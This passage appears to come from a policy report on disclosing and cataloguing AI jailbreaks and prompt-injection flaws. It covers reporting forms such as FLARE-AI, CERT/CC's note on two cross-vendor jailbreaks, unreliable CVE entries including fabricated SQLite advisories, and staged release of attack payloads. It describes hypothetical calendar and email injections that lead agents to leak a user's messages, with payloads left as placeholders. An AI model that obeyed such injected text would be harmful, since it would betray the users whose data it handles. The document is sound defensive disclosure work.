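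That address and a public form weaken Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report jailbreaks related to weapons. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offered a form for universal biological jailbreaks, with no mention of an application or an NDA. The page doesn't cover most of the later steps of coordinated disclosure, such as when Anthropic will reply or whether the finder may eventually publish.

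### The UK's principles for safeguard bypasses

British agencies have tried to adapt the practice of disclosing software vulnerabilities to jailbreaks. In September 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, which gives advice on programmes that invite people to get past a model's safeguards. Some of these programmes pay rewards and others only accept reports.

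*Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, by Rowe, recommends that a company have mature processes for security and disclosure before it invites outsiders to report flaws. Otherwise it could attract reports of dangerous jailbreaks and mishandle them. The company should also review its own safeguards beforehand and deal with the weaknesses it finds, so that researchers don't spend time reporting what it already knows.

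The programme then needs a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The agencies also want each report to be easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique identifier and tools to copy and share it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies warn that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

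The agencies drew partly on a public competition to attack AI agents, whose entries the AI Security Institute had helped judge. They left several important questions open, including how public a programme should be, how to rate a jailbreak without knowing where a customer will use the model, and how companies could work together on attacks that transfer between models.

### One form for many recipients

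At a 2024 workshop, AI and security researchers called for standard reports of AI flaws, more disclosure programmes, and better ways to share findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Shayne Longpre and other researchers developed these ideas in a 2025 paper, which proposed that companies accept reports of a wide range of flaws and offer safe harbours to good-faith researchers. It also proposed a coordination centre to pass reports to everyone affected. A common report format would let the centre do this without rewriting each report.

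Some of the same people have since built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems from AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. The forms ranged from 7 fields in one of OpenAI's to 53 in the one for ATLAS. Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.

The longest forms didn't necessarily include the most useful questions. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, which companies that receive reports want to know because it affects how quickly they must act. Companies also need the model's version and how the finder accessed it, since the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. On most forms, reporters were asked only for the model's name or had to provide the other details unprompted.

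Longpre and colleagues then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Researchers wanted a short form, while companies wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw. FLARE-AI is meant to satisfy both. It has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and it shows people only the questions that apply to their case.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the third answer is yes, FLARE-AI refers the person to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the material, because possessing or sending it can be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this.

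The finished report is in JSON-LD, a text format that labels information in a standard way so that programs at different organisations can interpret it. The reporter can download the file and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list of companies, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. A central store of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers.

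Delivering reports is the weakest part so far. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that FLARE-AI, at its launch in July 2026, was a demonstration that sent reports to only a few organisations. For other organisations, it produced a report that the reporter had to send, with a list of suggested recipients. Zhu and colleagues estimated that without FLARE-AI, filling in forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

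Researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found before, and their comments led to improvements such as an "unknown" option. These sessions could show whether people understood the form, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. A company that excludes jailbreaks can still reject a well-formatted report of one.

### A flaw in several companies' products

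Suppose the calendar attack works on agents from three companies, and nobody has used it to cause harm. A researcher opens FLARE-AI and answers no, yes and no to the first three questions. The researcher then names the products and versions, describes the attack, and adds the test invitation, "Title: Budget review. Description: [payload]".

Based on these answers, FLARE-AI suggests recipients, including the three companies, CERT/CC and some public databases. The researcher should leave out any database that might publish the report immediately, because that would break the embargo. The researcher could send it the report later, or send a version without the payload.

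The copy for CERT/CC goes to VINCE, the platform its staff use to discuss cases with vendors. Specialists from CERT/CC and a related AI security team review the report and, if they think it's justified, arrange disclosure with the companies. They can also look for other products with the same weakness. This helps because a researcher who found the attack in three agents may not have tested others, and FLARE-AI can't notify a company that nobody has identified.

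After the companies have fixed their products or the deadline has passed, CERT/CC can assign CVE numbers and publish a vulnerability note. If each product gets its own CVE number, the note can show readers that one attack affects all the products.

CERT/CC handled a real transferable flaw in 2025, before FLARE-AI existed. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost identical wording. The first affected eight services and the second affected seven. CERT/CC rated each jailbreak as low in severity on its own but considered the risk greater because so many services shared the weakness. It described both methods in general terms, credited the two people who had reported them, and published the note on 25 April:

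| Company | Date of notification | Days until publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, from 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, but promised to keep improving its model's security. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the same note lists DeepSeek among the affected services. The status of the other six companies is "Unknown". Microsoft's Copilot is also listed among the affected services, but Microsoft is not in the list of vendors.

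CERT/CC wrote in its note that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services to block the jailbreaks, but the note contains only DeepSeek's statement. Readers therefore can't tell which services are fixed. The note also has no CVE number, so a company that tracks vulnerabilities only by CVE number would miss it.

A tool like FLARE-AI that could deliver reports to all seven companies could have notified them on the same day. X would then have had 50 days before publication instead of 17. The other four companies that CERT/CC notified on 6 March already had 50 days, and none has a statement in the note.

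## Who curates the catalogues, and how reliable are the entries?

CERT/CC's note on the two jailbreaks lists DeepSeek as affected in one place and as "Not Affected" in another. To judge which is right, a reader would need to know who supplied each entry and whether anyone checked it. Checks are often limited, and both CVE's numbering authorities and AIR's curators can accept an entry without running the attack it describes. The person or company that supplied an entry may also benefit from it.

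### Who writes and who checks

| Catalogue | Who supplies entries | Who accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Vendors, researchers and anyone else who finds a vulnerability | A numbering authority, often the product's vendor |
| ATLAS | Security companies, researchers and other outside organisations | MITRE staff, who edit the submissions |
| AVID | Volunteers, and programs that import records and test results | Volunteers |
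| AIR | Its own researchers, who search public sources | One curator, followed by one reviewer |

CVE divides curation among the most organisations. Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, counted 453 numbering authorities in April 2025 (*Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*). MITRE, the authority of last resort, takes requests from suppliers and anyone else who finds a vulnerability through a web form linked from its *Contacting the CVE Program*. MITRE also runs the programme's secretariat and oversees many of the other authorities, so it partly supervises its own work.

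ATLAS has a central editor, which makes consistent labelling easier. AVID's volunteers save a lot of typing by importing reports, but they also import any errors in the originals. A mistake copied from a CVE record, for example, stays in AVID until someone corrects it there as well.

In AIR, a single curator made or settled all the initial labels. A second person then read all 487 records but could see those labels. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this was not independent labelling, so they don't report how often the two people agreed. A reviewer who sees the label "agent acted" may accept it even if they would have chosen a different label without seeing it.

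The curator flagged 113 records in which the agent's role was debatable. Among records labelled "agent acted", 33% involve realised harm. That share ranges from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable cases are settled. The range accounts only for the doubtful cases that the curator noticed.

### CVE's contract with CISA

All four catalogues use CVE numbers to some extent, and the CVE programme depends on a single customer, CISA, which contracts MITRE to run it. In April 2025 MITRE warned that this contract was about to expire. Existing records would stay online, but MITRE would add no new ones after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, expected a lapse to harm national vulnerability databases, security tools and responses to attacks.

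CISA extended the contract on 15 April and reported no interruption. Hartman later denied that there had been a funding problem, calling the episode a "contract administration issue". Barsoum, however, thanked CISA for having "identified incremental funding". The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) cites federal documents showing that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the extension lasted only until March 2026.

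CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract so that it is no longer about to expire. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) also cites unnamed sources who believe that CVE now has a protected line in CISA's budget. In June 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. These changes make a sudden lapse less likely, but they also tie CVE more closely to an agency whose budget has been cut.

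### The National Vulnerability Database's backlog

A new CVE record often contains little more than a description and some links. Analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to add scores and product names to every record, but NIST stopped aiming for this on 15 April 2026. It now gives priority to vulnerabilities that could do widespread damage, including those in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The rest still appear in the NVD, but are labelled "lowest priority" and have no date for analysis. NIST also removed records that had been in the queue since before March.

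*NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) quotes NIST's Harold Booth telling a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there." His team had analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 new records for 2026. At its 2025 pace, the NVD would analyse fewer than half of them.

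Volume is only one cause of the backlog at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the backlog to February 2024, when NIST let the contract for its analysts lapse. CISA, which had paid about half of the NVD's costs the year before, had also stopped contributing. NIST promised to clear the backlog by September 2024 but had no plan to do it. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

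Meanwhile, CISA had set up its own programme to analyse records. CISA and NIST used the same contractor and duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times. NIST was also slow to analyse some vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting. The inspectors thought NIST should analyse these within one weekday, but it missed that limit for 34% of the 226 they reviewed.

NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. NIST officials told the inspectors that whoever submits a vulnerability might give a biased score, but offered no evidence. A flaw like EchoLeak, which Microsoft scored higher than the NVD did, might carry only the vendor's score today.

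Honest assessors also disagree. The inspectors had three of their own specialists score a random sample of vulnerabilities, with two rating each one. The two gave identical answers to the CVSS questions for only 8 of 69 vulnerabilities (12%). A single different answer counted as a disagreement, so some of the final scores may have been close. Still, readers who see only one score can't tell how much a second assessor's score would have differed.

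Missing product names may cause more trouble than missing scores. CISA stopped adding machine-readable names in December 2024, partly because the work took so long, and the NVD became the only government source. In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on product identifiers, supported the plan but said it ignored the main problem, which is that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records have no machine-readable identifier (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). A scanner can't reliably match such a record to the software on a company's computers. Flaws in little-known agent frameworks seem especially likely to lack identifiers, because few of them will meet NIST's criteria unless somebody exploits them.

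NIST hopes that AI can take over some of the work. In August 2026 it asked the public for ideas about the NVD's future, with a deadline of 13 October. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* also introduces V-etalon, an AI tool it is building to help analyse records. One of NIST's questions is which tasks should stay under human review, according to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*. Scoring may be one such task, because when the inspectors tried an AI model on their sample, its scores were about as inconsistent as their specialists'.

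### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

Richard Hipp created SQLite, a free database engine built into many other programs. On 29 July 2026, security analysts began emailing him about dozens of new vulnerabilities in it that didn't seem to exist. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026) warned users that they could probably assume any new CVE against SQLite was fake.

The security company JFrog examined six CVE entries for SQLite. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, compared each description with the source code of the version it named. One attributed the flaw to a function that SQLite's developers added only in 2025, long after that version came out. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had 2,706 lines. A third described a fix in a newer release, but the file in question hadn't changed. Berger also ran the proof of concept supplied with each description.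 None of the six proofs of concept caused a crash, and three weren't valid input.

JFrog then examined all 55 advisories that the same GitHub account had published and concluded that 54 were entirely made up. The other described a real bug, but its details were unverified. Not all 55 had become public CVE records by then. In the security mailing list post *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, Coopersmith (2026) counted several dozen CVE numbers, only some of which were already on the CVE website.

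JFrog attributes the advisories to a language model because an AI-text detector flagged them. Such detectors make mistakes, so the evidence that a language model wrote the advisories is much weaker than the evidence that the vulnerabilities are false.

The false reports got through several stages:

1. Somebody published the advisories from a new GitHub account and asked MITRE for CVE numbers. Berger points out that MITRE's public form involves no real identity check.
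2. MITRE assigned the numbers without contacting SQLite's developers, according to Hipp.
3. The NVD listed the records with additional details from CISA, as SC Media reports. Three of the six that JFrog examined had critical scores and three had high ones.
4. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gave one of them the maximum score of 10, then lowered it to 7.6 a day later.

Nobody had to reproduce the bug at any stage. A later reader could easily assume that someone had, especially since the NVD's analysts used to examine every record.

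MITRE rejected the records on 31 July, two days after Hipp's warning. Hipp complained that MITRE accepted a CVE from anybody without validation but demanded plenty before taking one down. He credited the removal to pressure from other organisations. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, was more sympathetic to MITRE. He explained that authorities that assign CVEs for other people's products work on an honour system, because they often lack the money, software or details to test a report. That defence is fair for expensive or obscure products but weaker for SQLite, because anyone can download its source code and quickly see that the cited lines don't exist.

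SQLite could become its own numbering authority and control future reports, but Hipp looked at the procedure and decided that he already had "enough process" in his life.

### Programs that trust a record

A skilled person might have noticed these errors within minutes, but much of the use of CVE records is automated. A scanner compares version numbers and raises an alarm, and another program may open an urgent repair job for anything with a critical score. Neither checks SQLite's source code, and AVID's import tool could also have copied a false record without that check.

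Berger worries more about AI agents that repair software. An agent that received one of these records might search for the missing function, fail to find it, and then change some other piece of working code. An attacker could try to exploit this by inventing a vulnerability whose recommended fix weakens the product. Nobody has suggested that the SQLite reports were written for this purpose.

AI can also help catch false reports. The Linux company SUSE told Hipp that it had run many of the CVEs through Claude, which classified them as fabricated. The results probably differ because SUSE used the model to question the records, whereas telling an agent to repair a vulnerability implies that there is one.

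The SQLite reports were also unusually easy to disprove, because they included proofs of concept and SQLite's code is public. A false report about a hosted agent would be much harder to expose. Outsiders can't inspect the source code, and a failed attack doesn't prove the report false, because the vendor may have changed the model since. An attack may also work only some of the time. If somebody invented a prompt injection and claimed that it worked one time in ten, a tester would need 29 failures in a row to reject that rate at the usual 5% significance level (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Even then, whoever filed the report could reply that the tester had used the wrong settings.

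### Gold Eagle

A new US government scheme could do some of this checking. President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities on 2 June 2026, and the White House announced its launch, under the name Gold Eagle, on 14 July. Under the order, its members are to coordinate scanning, validate the vulnerabilities they find, and decide which to repair first, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that it works inside VINCE, the platform that also carries CERT/CC's discussions with vendors.

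When it announced Gold Eagle, the White House (2026) said the scheme had already begun to collect and prioritise vulnerabilities and to coordinate their verification. It also promised less duplicate scanning. If two banks no longer scan the same program, they won't both report the same bug. But researchers outside the scheme can still report a bug that its members have found, and somebody has to notice that the reports match.

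The announcement gives no figures for how many reports Gold Eagle has validated or rejected. It also doesn't require validation before a CVE number is assigned, so a false report submitted directly through MITRE's form could still receive one. It covers software vulnerabilities and doesn't mention jailbreaks.

### Who gains from an entry

Security companies supply much of the content in the AI catalogues. Zenity helped write ATLAS's techniques for agents, and HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw became an ATLAS case study. A company that sells protection for agents benefits when a respected catalogue lists the attacks its product can detect. Kumar and colleagues, who created AIR, declare that their employer also sells products for securing agents, and that this conflict of interest is relevant to how they collected and labelled records.

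Vendors that assign CVE IDs to flaws in their own products have an incentive to omit flaws or describe them vaguely, because a clear record is more embarrassing. Vendors also help to run the CVE programme. Employees of Microsoft, Red Hat and Broadcom attended the CVE board's August 2026 meeting, alongside staff from CISA and NIST.

For researchers, a CVE number can serve as proof of skill, much as a post to Bugtraq did in the 1990s. AI makes it easier to find bugs and claim credit for them in bulk. At its August meeting, the CVE Program's board discussed a trial called the Frontier AI Researcher CNA Pilot ("CNA" stands for CVE Numbering Authority). According to the minutes, the trial stays within existing rules, but members wanted a small group to look again at scope, duplicates and credit for vulnerabilities found with AI.

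None of this proves that anyone has distorted an entry. Catalogues also have good reason to rely on people with an interest, because those people know the most and there would be few contributors without them. A vendor can score a vulnerability using information that it hasn't made public, while the NVD's analysts have only public sources. Hipp could have dismissed the false SQLite reports almost at once if MITRE had asked him. Companies whose business is attacking agents are among the few that can describe a new technique accurately.

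Vendors cannot veto a CVE entry, because CVE's rules let another authority assign a number to a flaw when the vendor refuses. Relying on an outside authority has a weakness, as in the SQLite case, where the authority accepted a stranger's claim without consulting the people who knew the code.

### A few prolific publishers

A catalogue can mislead even when every entry is accurate, because some people publish far more than others. In AIR, ten sources, the largest of which is Rehberger's blog, supplied 170 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Only 14 of those 170 records (8%) involve realised harm, compared with 67 of the other 166. Removing the ten sources therefore raises the share of records involving realised harm from 24% to 40%.

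Neither 24% nor 40% is the correct figure for agents in general. Removing Rehberger's findings would discard real flaws in widely used products, and the remaining records come from people with their own reasons to publish.

Relying on so few publishers also widens the margin of error. Treating every record as separate evidence gives a 95% interval of 20% to 29%, but 75 records from one blog reflect one person's interests and methods. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole sources instead of single records, the interval widened to 15% to 38%. Neither interval accounts for events that nobody published or that appeared only in other languages, since the researchers searched in English.

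### Source rules, quarantine and corrections

AIR has the most explicit safeguards of the four catalogues. Its curators quarantine leads without a retrievable source and grade their confidence in each record, so users can repeat a calculation with the stronger evidence alone. For the 336 records, this lowers the share with realised harm from 24% to 22%. The quality of individual sources therefore seems to affect this share much less than the choice of sources.

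These rules might have let in the invented SQLite vulnerabilities if those had concerned an AI agent. Each had a source that anyone could retrieve and quote, and some also had official CVE records for a few days.

Correcting entries therefore matters as much as deciding which ones to admit. Kumar and colleagues plan to have corrections to AIR handled independently of their employer, which would help a vendor who disputes an entry written by a competitor. This process was not yet running when they completed the catalogue in September 2026. CVE can already reject a record, as it did with one for SQLite, but a company that has copied the record must notice the rejection to correct its own copy.

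Readers could judge reliability more easily if catalogues published their error rates. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck told Starks that CISA could already measure many of the quality signs in its September plan, but doesn't share the results. Useful figures would include how many records CVE's authorities later reject and how long each rejection takes. An authority could also estimate how many of its new entries are false by trying to reproduce a random sample each month, which would take far less work than testing all of them.

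## How much of an attack should a catalogue publish, and to whom?

To check an entry by reproducing it, a curator needs a working copy of the attack. Most other readers don't. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email needs to know what the attack does, which products it affects and what to switch off. A catalogue can therefore give different readers different levels of detail, from a bare category to a packaged test, and can change those levels over time. Five policies are already in use:

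| Policy | Who gets the payload | Who misses out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full public release | Everyone at once | Nobody, though users may have no fix | Attackers copy the payload |
| Public entry without payload | Nobody, from the catalogue itself | Outsiders who want to test the claim | The description is enough to rebuild the attack |
| Release after a fix or a fixed delay | Vendors first, everyone later | Users and other developers, until the date | The date arrives and the attack still works |
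| Vetted access | Approved testers or security companies | Newcomers, and companies in some countries | A member leaks, or may not warn others |
| Private exchange among companies | Members | Other vendors, researchers and the public | Members share little and outsiders can't tell |

### From full release to fixed delays

RoguePlanet, a flaw in Microsoft's Defender security software, became public in June 2026 with a proof of concept and no patch. *Microsoft says it's hard at work on a patch* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a week later the flaw had a CVE number and Microsoft was working on a fix. The publicity may have sped up Microsoft's work, but for at least that week attackers could read the code while users had no update to install. People also publish jailbreaks this way. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes an X user who put a collection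 of jailbreaks for leading models on GitHub.

AIR publishes descriptions, short excerpts and links, but no new payloads. Kumar and colleagues concede that the catalogue could still make exploit research easier to find. All of AIR's records come from public sources, some of which print the attack in full, so leaving the full attack out of AIR avoids spreading it further but can't keep it secret. The same policy would protect more people in a catalogue that received unpublished reports.

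Software companies more often wait to publish. Anthropic describes the convention as publication 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to install it. According to Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, 38% of critical exposures from its monthly updates remain unpatched for more than five days. The extra 45 days are unnecessary for a hosted agent if the vendor has updated every customer, unless another vendor's agent has the same flaw. If nobody can fix the flaw completely, the attack will still work at the deadline.

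### The Traffic Light Protocol

People who receive an unpublished report need to know whether they may forward it. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) provides four labels for this, one of which has a stricter version. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines them. FIRST is an international forum of security response teams, and version 2.0 of its protocol has been in force since August 2022. The last column below suggests how a catalogue of attacks on agents could use the labels:

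| Label | With whom recipients may share | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else | A call between the finder and a vendor's engineers |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues who need to know | The packaged test |
| TLP:AMBER | Those colleagues, and clients who need to know | Early advice for a vendor's customers |
| TLP:GREEN | Their community, but not through public channels | A general warning to developers of agents |
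| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public entry |

TLP:CLEAR is meant for information with little or no foreseeable risk of misuse, so a working payload for an agent that is still vulnerable would not qualify. TLP:GREEN is also too loose for such a payload, because it allows sharing within a "community", which can include every cybersecurity practitioner in a country.

The labels depend on trust. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) commits the US government to respecting them on information people share voluntarily, unless law or policy requires otherwise, but says they are "not legally binding". They also don't require encryption. A label can't stop a dishonest recipient from sharing a report, or protect the report from someone who breaks into the recipient's computer.

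### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft's Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in 2008, gives security companies details of vulnerabilities under contract, shortly before the monthly patches come out. The companies use the details to update products that block attacks, which protects customers who are slow to install the patch. Depending on its tier, a member gets the details 6 hours, 24 hours or 5 days ahead. A fourth tier, by invitation only, helps test Microsoft's guidance. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and must report which vulnerabilities they built protections for. Microsoft doesn't admit companies that make attack tools, including tools for penetration testers.

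Microsoft's non-disclosure agreement with its partners hasn't prevented leaks. In March 2012, two days after Microsoft patched a serious Windows vulnerability, exploit code for it appeared in public. The code could crash a computer but not take it over. *Proof-of-Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012) said the code seemed to match what Microsoft had given its partners. Microsoft investigated and removed a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, for breaching the agreement (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*).

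Later suspected leaks involved much more damage. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of vulnerabilities in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign. In 2025 attackers broke into more than 400 organisations through vulnerabilities in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Members had received warnings about SharePoint on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, thought a leak from a member was the most likely explanation, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft said only that it had several theories, and nobody has publicly established the cause.

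Microsoft then restricted what some members receive. A 2021 Chinese law requires companies to report vulnerabilities to a government ministry within 48 hours. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to companies subject to such laws and gave them a general written description instead. Under the current rules, they get that description six hours before the patches. These restrictions limit what the companies could pass on, but leave their customers with weaker protection.

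A similar programme for agents would need different members. A security company can often write a rule that recognises an exploit for ordinary software, but an attacker can reword a prompt injection to get past a filter. Developers of other agents most need early details, because they can check their own approval steps and permissions.

Secrecy rules can also be too strict. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, at first barred partners from sharing findings outside their own organisations, so a bank that found a flaw in widely used software couldn't have told another bank. In May 2026 Anthropic began letting partners warn other security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built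 behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* reports that about 50 companies were taking part by then.

### Exchanges among companies

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative began in autumn 2024. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of the group that receives anonymised reports (MITRE, 2024). Colter and colleagues list details that help other defenders, such as which AI components were affected and how the incident was detected. Anonymity makes it easier for a company to admit an attack, but readers who don't know which product failed can't decide whether to stop using it.

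The scheme also depends on companies volunteering information. Cunningham and Dotter reviewed MITRE's wider project in May 2026 but did not report how many incidents members had shared. An essay from the AI Incident Database argues that companies withhold information for fear of lawsuits.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by large AI developers, runs a smaller exchange. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged vulnerabilities and whole collections of jailbreaks.

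The Forum has six members, which its executive director named in testimony to Congress as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). CERT/CC's 2025 note on two jailbreaks listed seven vendors, three of which (DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X) are not members. Smaller companies that build agents on other companies' models, such as Cognition, are not members either, although many repairs for prompt injection have to be made in their software.

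Outsiders also can't tell how well the exchange works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to reveal how much its members use the exchange. The Forum has no role in mandatory incident reporting, and the workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal reporting duties. That concern is reasonable, because a company might not tell a rival about a jailbreak if doing so started a legal deadline. Publishing yearly totals, such as the number of reports and the median time to a fix, would reveal much less than publishing the reports.

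### Attacks held back for testing

Another reason to keep test attacks secret is that developers can fit a defence to public ones, such as those in AgentDojo and InjecAgent. One remedy is to publish only part of a test set. The owner of 1,000 attacks, for example, could release 700 chosen at random and run the other 300 privately. If an agent falls for 5% of the public attacks and 25% of the private ones, its developer has probably fitted the defence to the public attacks. The margin of error on the 25% figure is about 5 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Choosing at random matters because otherwise the private attacks might be harder to resist.

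Anthropic already keeps test material secret in its biological bounty, where participants may not reveal the questions. Each time the owner of a private attack runs it on a hosted agent, the text passes through the vendor's servers, and the vendor could find it in the logs. The owner therefore has to replace some attacks regularly. Other researchers have to trust that the private attacks are fair, unless the owner lets an independent tester inspect them.

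### What should move an entry between levels

Whether a fix exists matters most, because once a flaw is fixed, its payload endangers only people who haven't updated. For an agent, a vendor's announcement isn't enough to establish that the fix works, so an independent tester should rerun the attack enough times to detect a low success rate. If no complete fix is likely, the catalogue should publish a description and advice for users on a set date, but leave out the payload.

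When many systems share a flaw, more developers need the details, but a public payload could do more damage. The catalogue's maintainers should therefore share the details privately with more developers and wait longer before publishing the payload.

How much a payload adds to the description of an attack varies widely. An attacker who knew only that EchoLeak began with a crafted email would still have had to work out much of the attack. But if almost any polite request in an email would work, withholding one particular wording protects few people, and publishing it does little for defenders except give them a standard text for retesting.

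Once attackers are using an attack, keeping it secret mainly leaves defenders uninformed. But the exact text may be known to only one criminal group, and publishing it would make it available to thousands of less skilled people. A catalogue should immediately publish the description, the signs of an attack and the best available protection, but withhold the exact text until the products known to be vulnerable are fixed or the text is already easy to find.

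The last consideration is whether outsiders can verify the claim without the payload. Intel could call the flaw Ferguson found theoretical because he had withheld the details. A catalogue can answer such a denial if two independent testers confirm the result and state the product version, the number of trials and the success rate. The finder can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the payload. The finder should add a long random string to the payload before computing the hash, or attackers could use the hash to check their guesses. If the catalogue later releases the payload and the string, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The hash proves only that the finder had the text when the hash was published, so the testers still have to establish that the payload works.

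### One attack on email agents over a year

Suppose a researcher discovers that a single email can make agents from four companies forward the user's recent messages to a stranger. The email looks like a supplier's note and ends with "[payload]". Companies A and B host their agents, C sells software that customers install, and D doesn't answer its mail. The attack succeeds in 300 of 1,000 trials on each agent. A catalogue that followed these considerations might release the details like this:

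| Time | The public sees | Vetted testers see | Vendors see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Nothing | The packaged test, which two of them run to confirm the result | The packaged test, marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT |
| Week 4 | Nothing | The same test, which they try on other agents and find that E's fails too | Test results for their own products. A and B have fixed theirs, and E receives the test |
| Day 90 | The technique, affected products, success rates, state of each fix, a hash, and advice to require approval for outgoing mail | Results for each new version | A draft of the entry a week ahead. C and E release patches |
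| Day 135 | The full procedure, with a mock mailbox and success check but "[payload]" in place of the text | The complete test | The complete test, which other developers can ask a tester to run |
| One year | A year of test results, and the date of the next review | The complete test and known variants | Results and variants for their own products |

The public learns nothing for 90 days, which is the most uncomfortable part of the plan. A user of D's agent could lose messages in that time without having been warned. If a vendor found the attack in its logs in week 6, the catalogue would publish the day-90 entry that day. D can't delay publication by not responding. The entry lists D's product as unfixed, with advice to users to disconnect it from their email, which puts pressure on D without giving anyone the payload.

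The catalogue publishes the procedure on day 135 so that customers of C and E have 45 days to install their patches. Publication puts D's users at greater risk, but they have had the same 45 days to act on the warning. It also lets other developers build their own test.

Suppose that, in month 8, a routine retest finds that the attack succeeds in 40 of 1,000 trials on A's newest model. The update has partly reopened the flaw, and A repairs it within two days. Catching such regressions is a practical reason for vetted testers to keep the payload after a fix. At the end of the year, the attack still succeeds against D's agent in about 300 of 1,000 trials, so the catalogue keeps the payload private and schedules another review in six months. If D had repaired or withdrawn its product, and the testers had found no other agent at risk, the catalogue could have published the payload as a historical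 example and let readers check it against the hash.

### Do gates favour incumbents?

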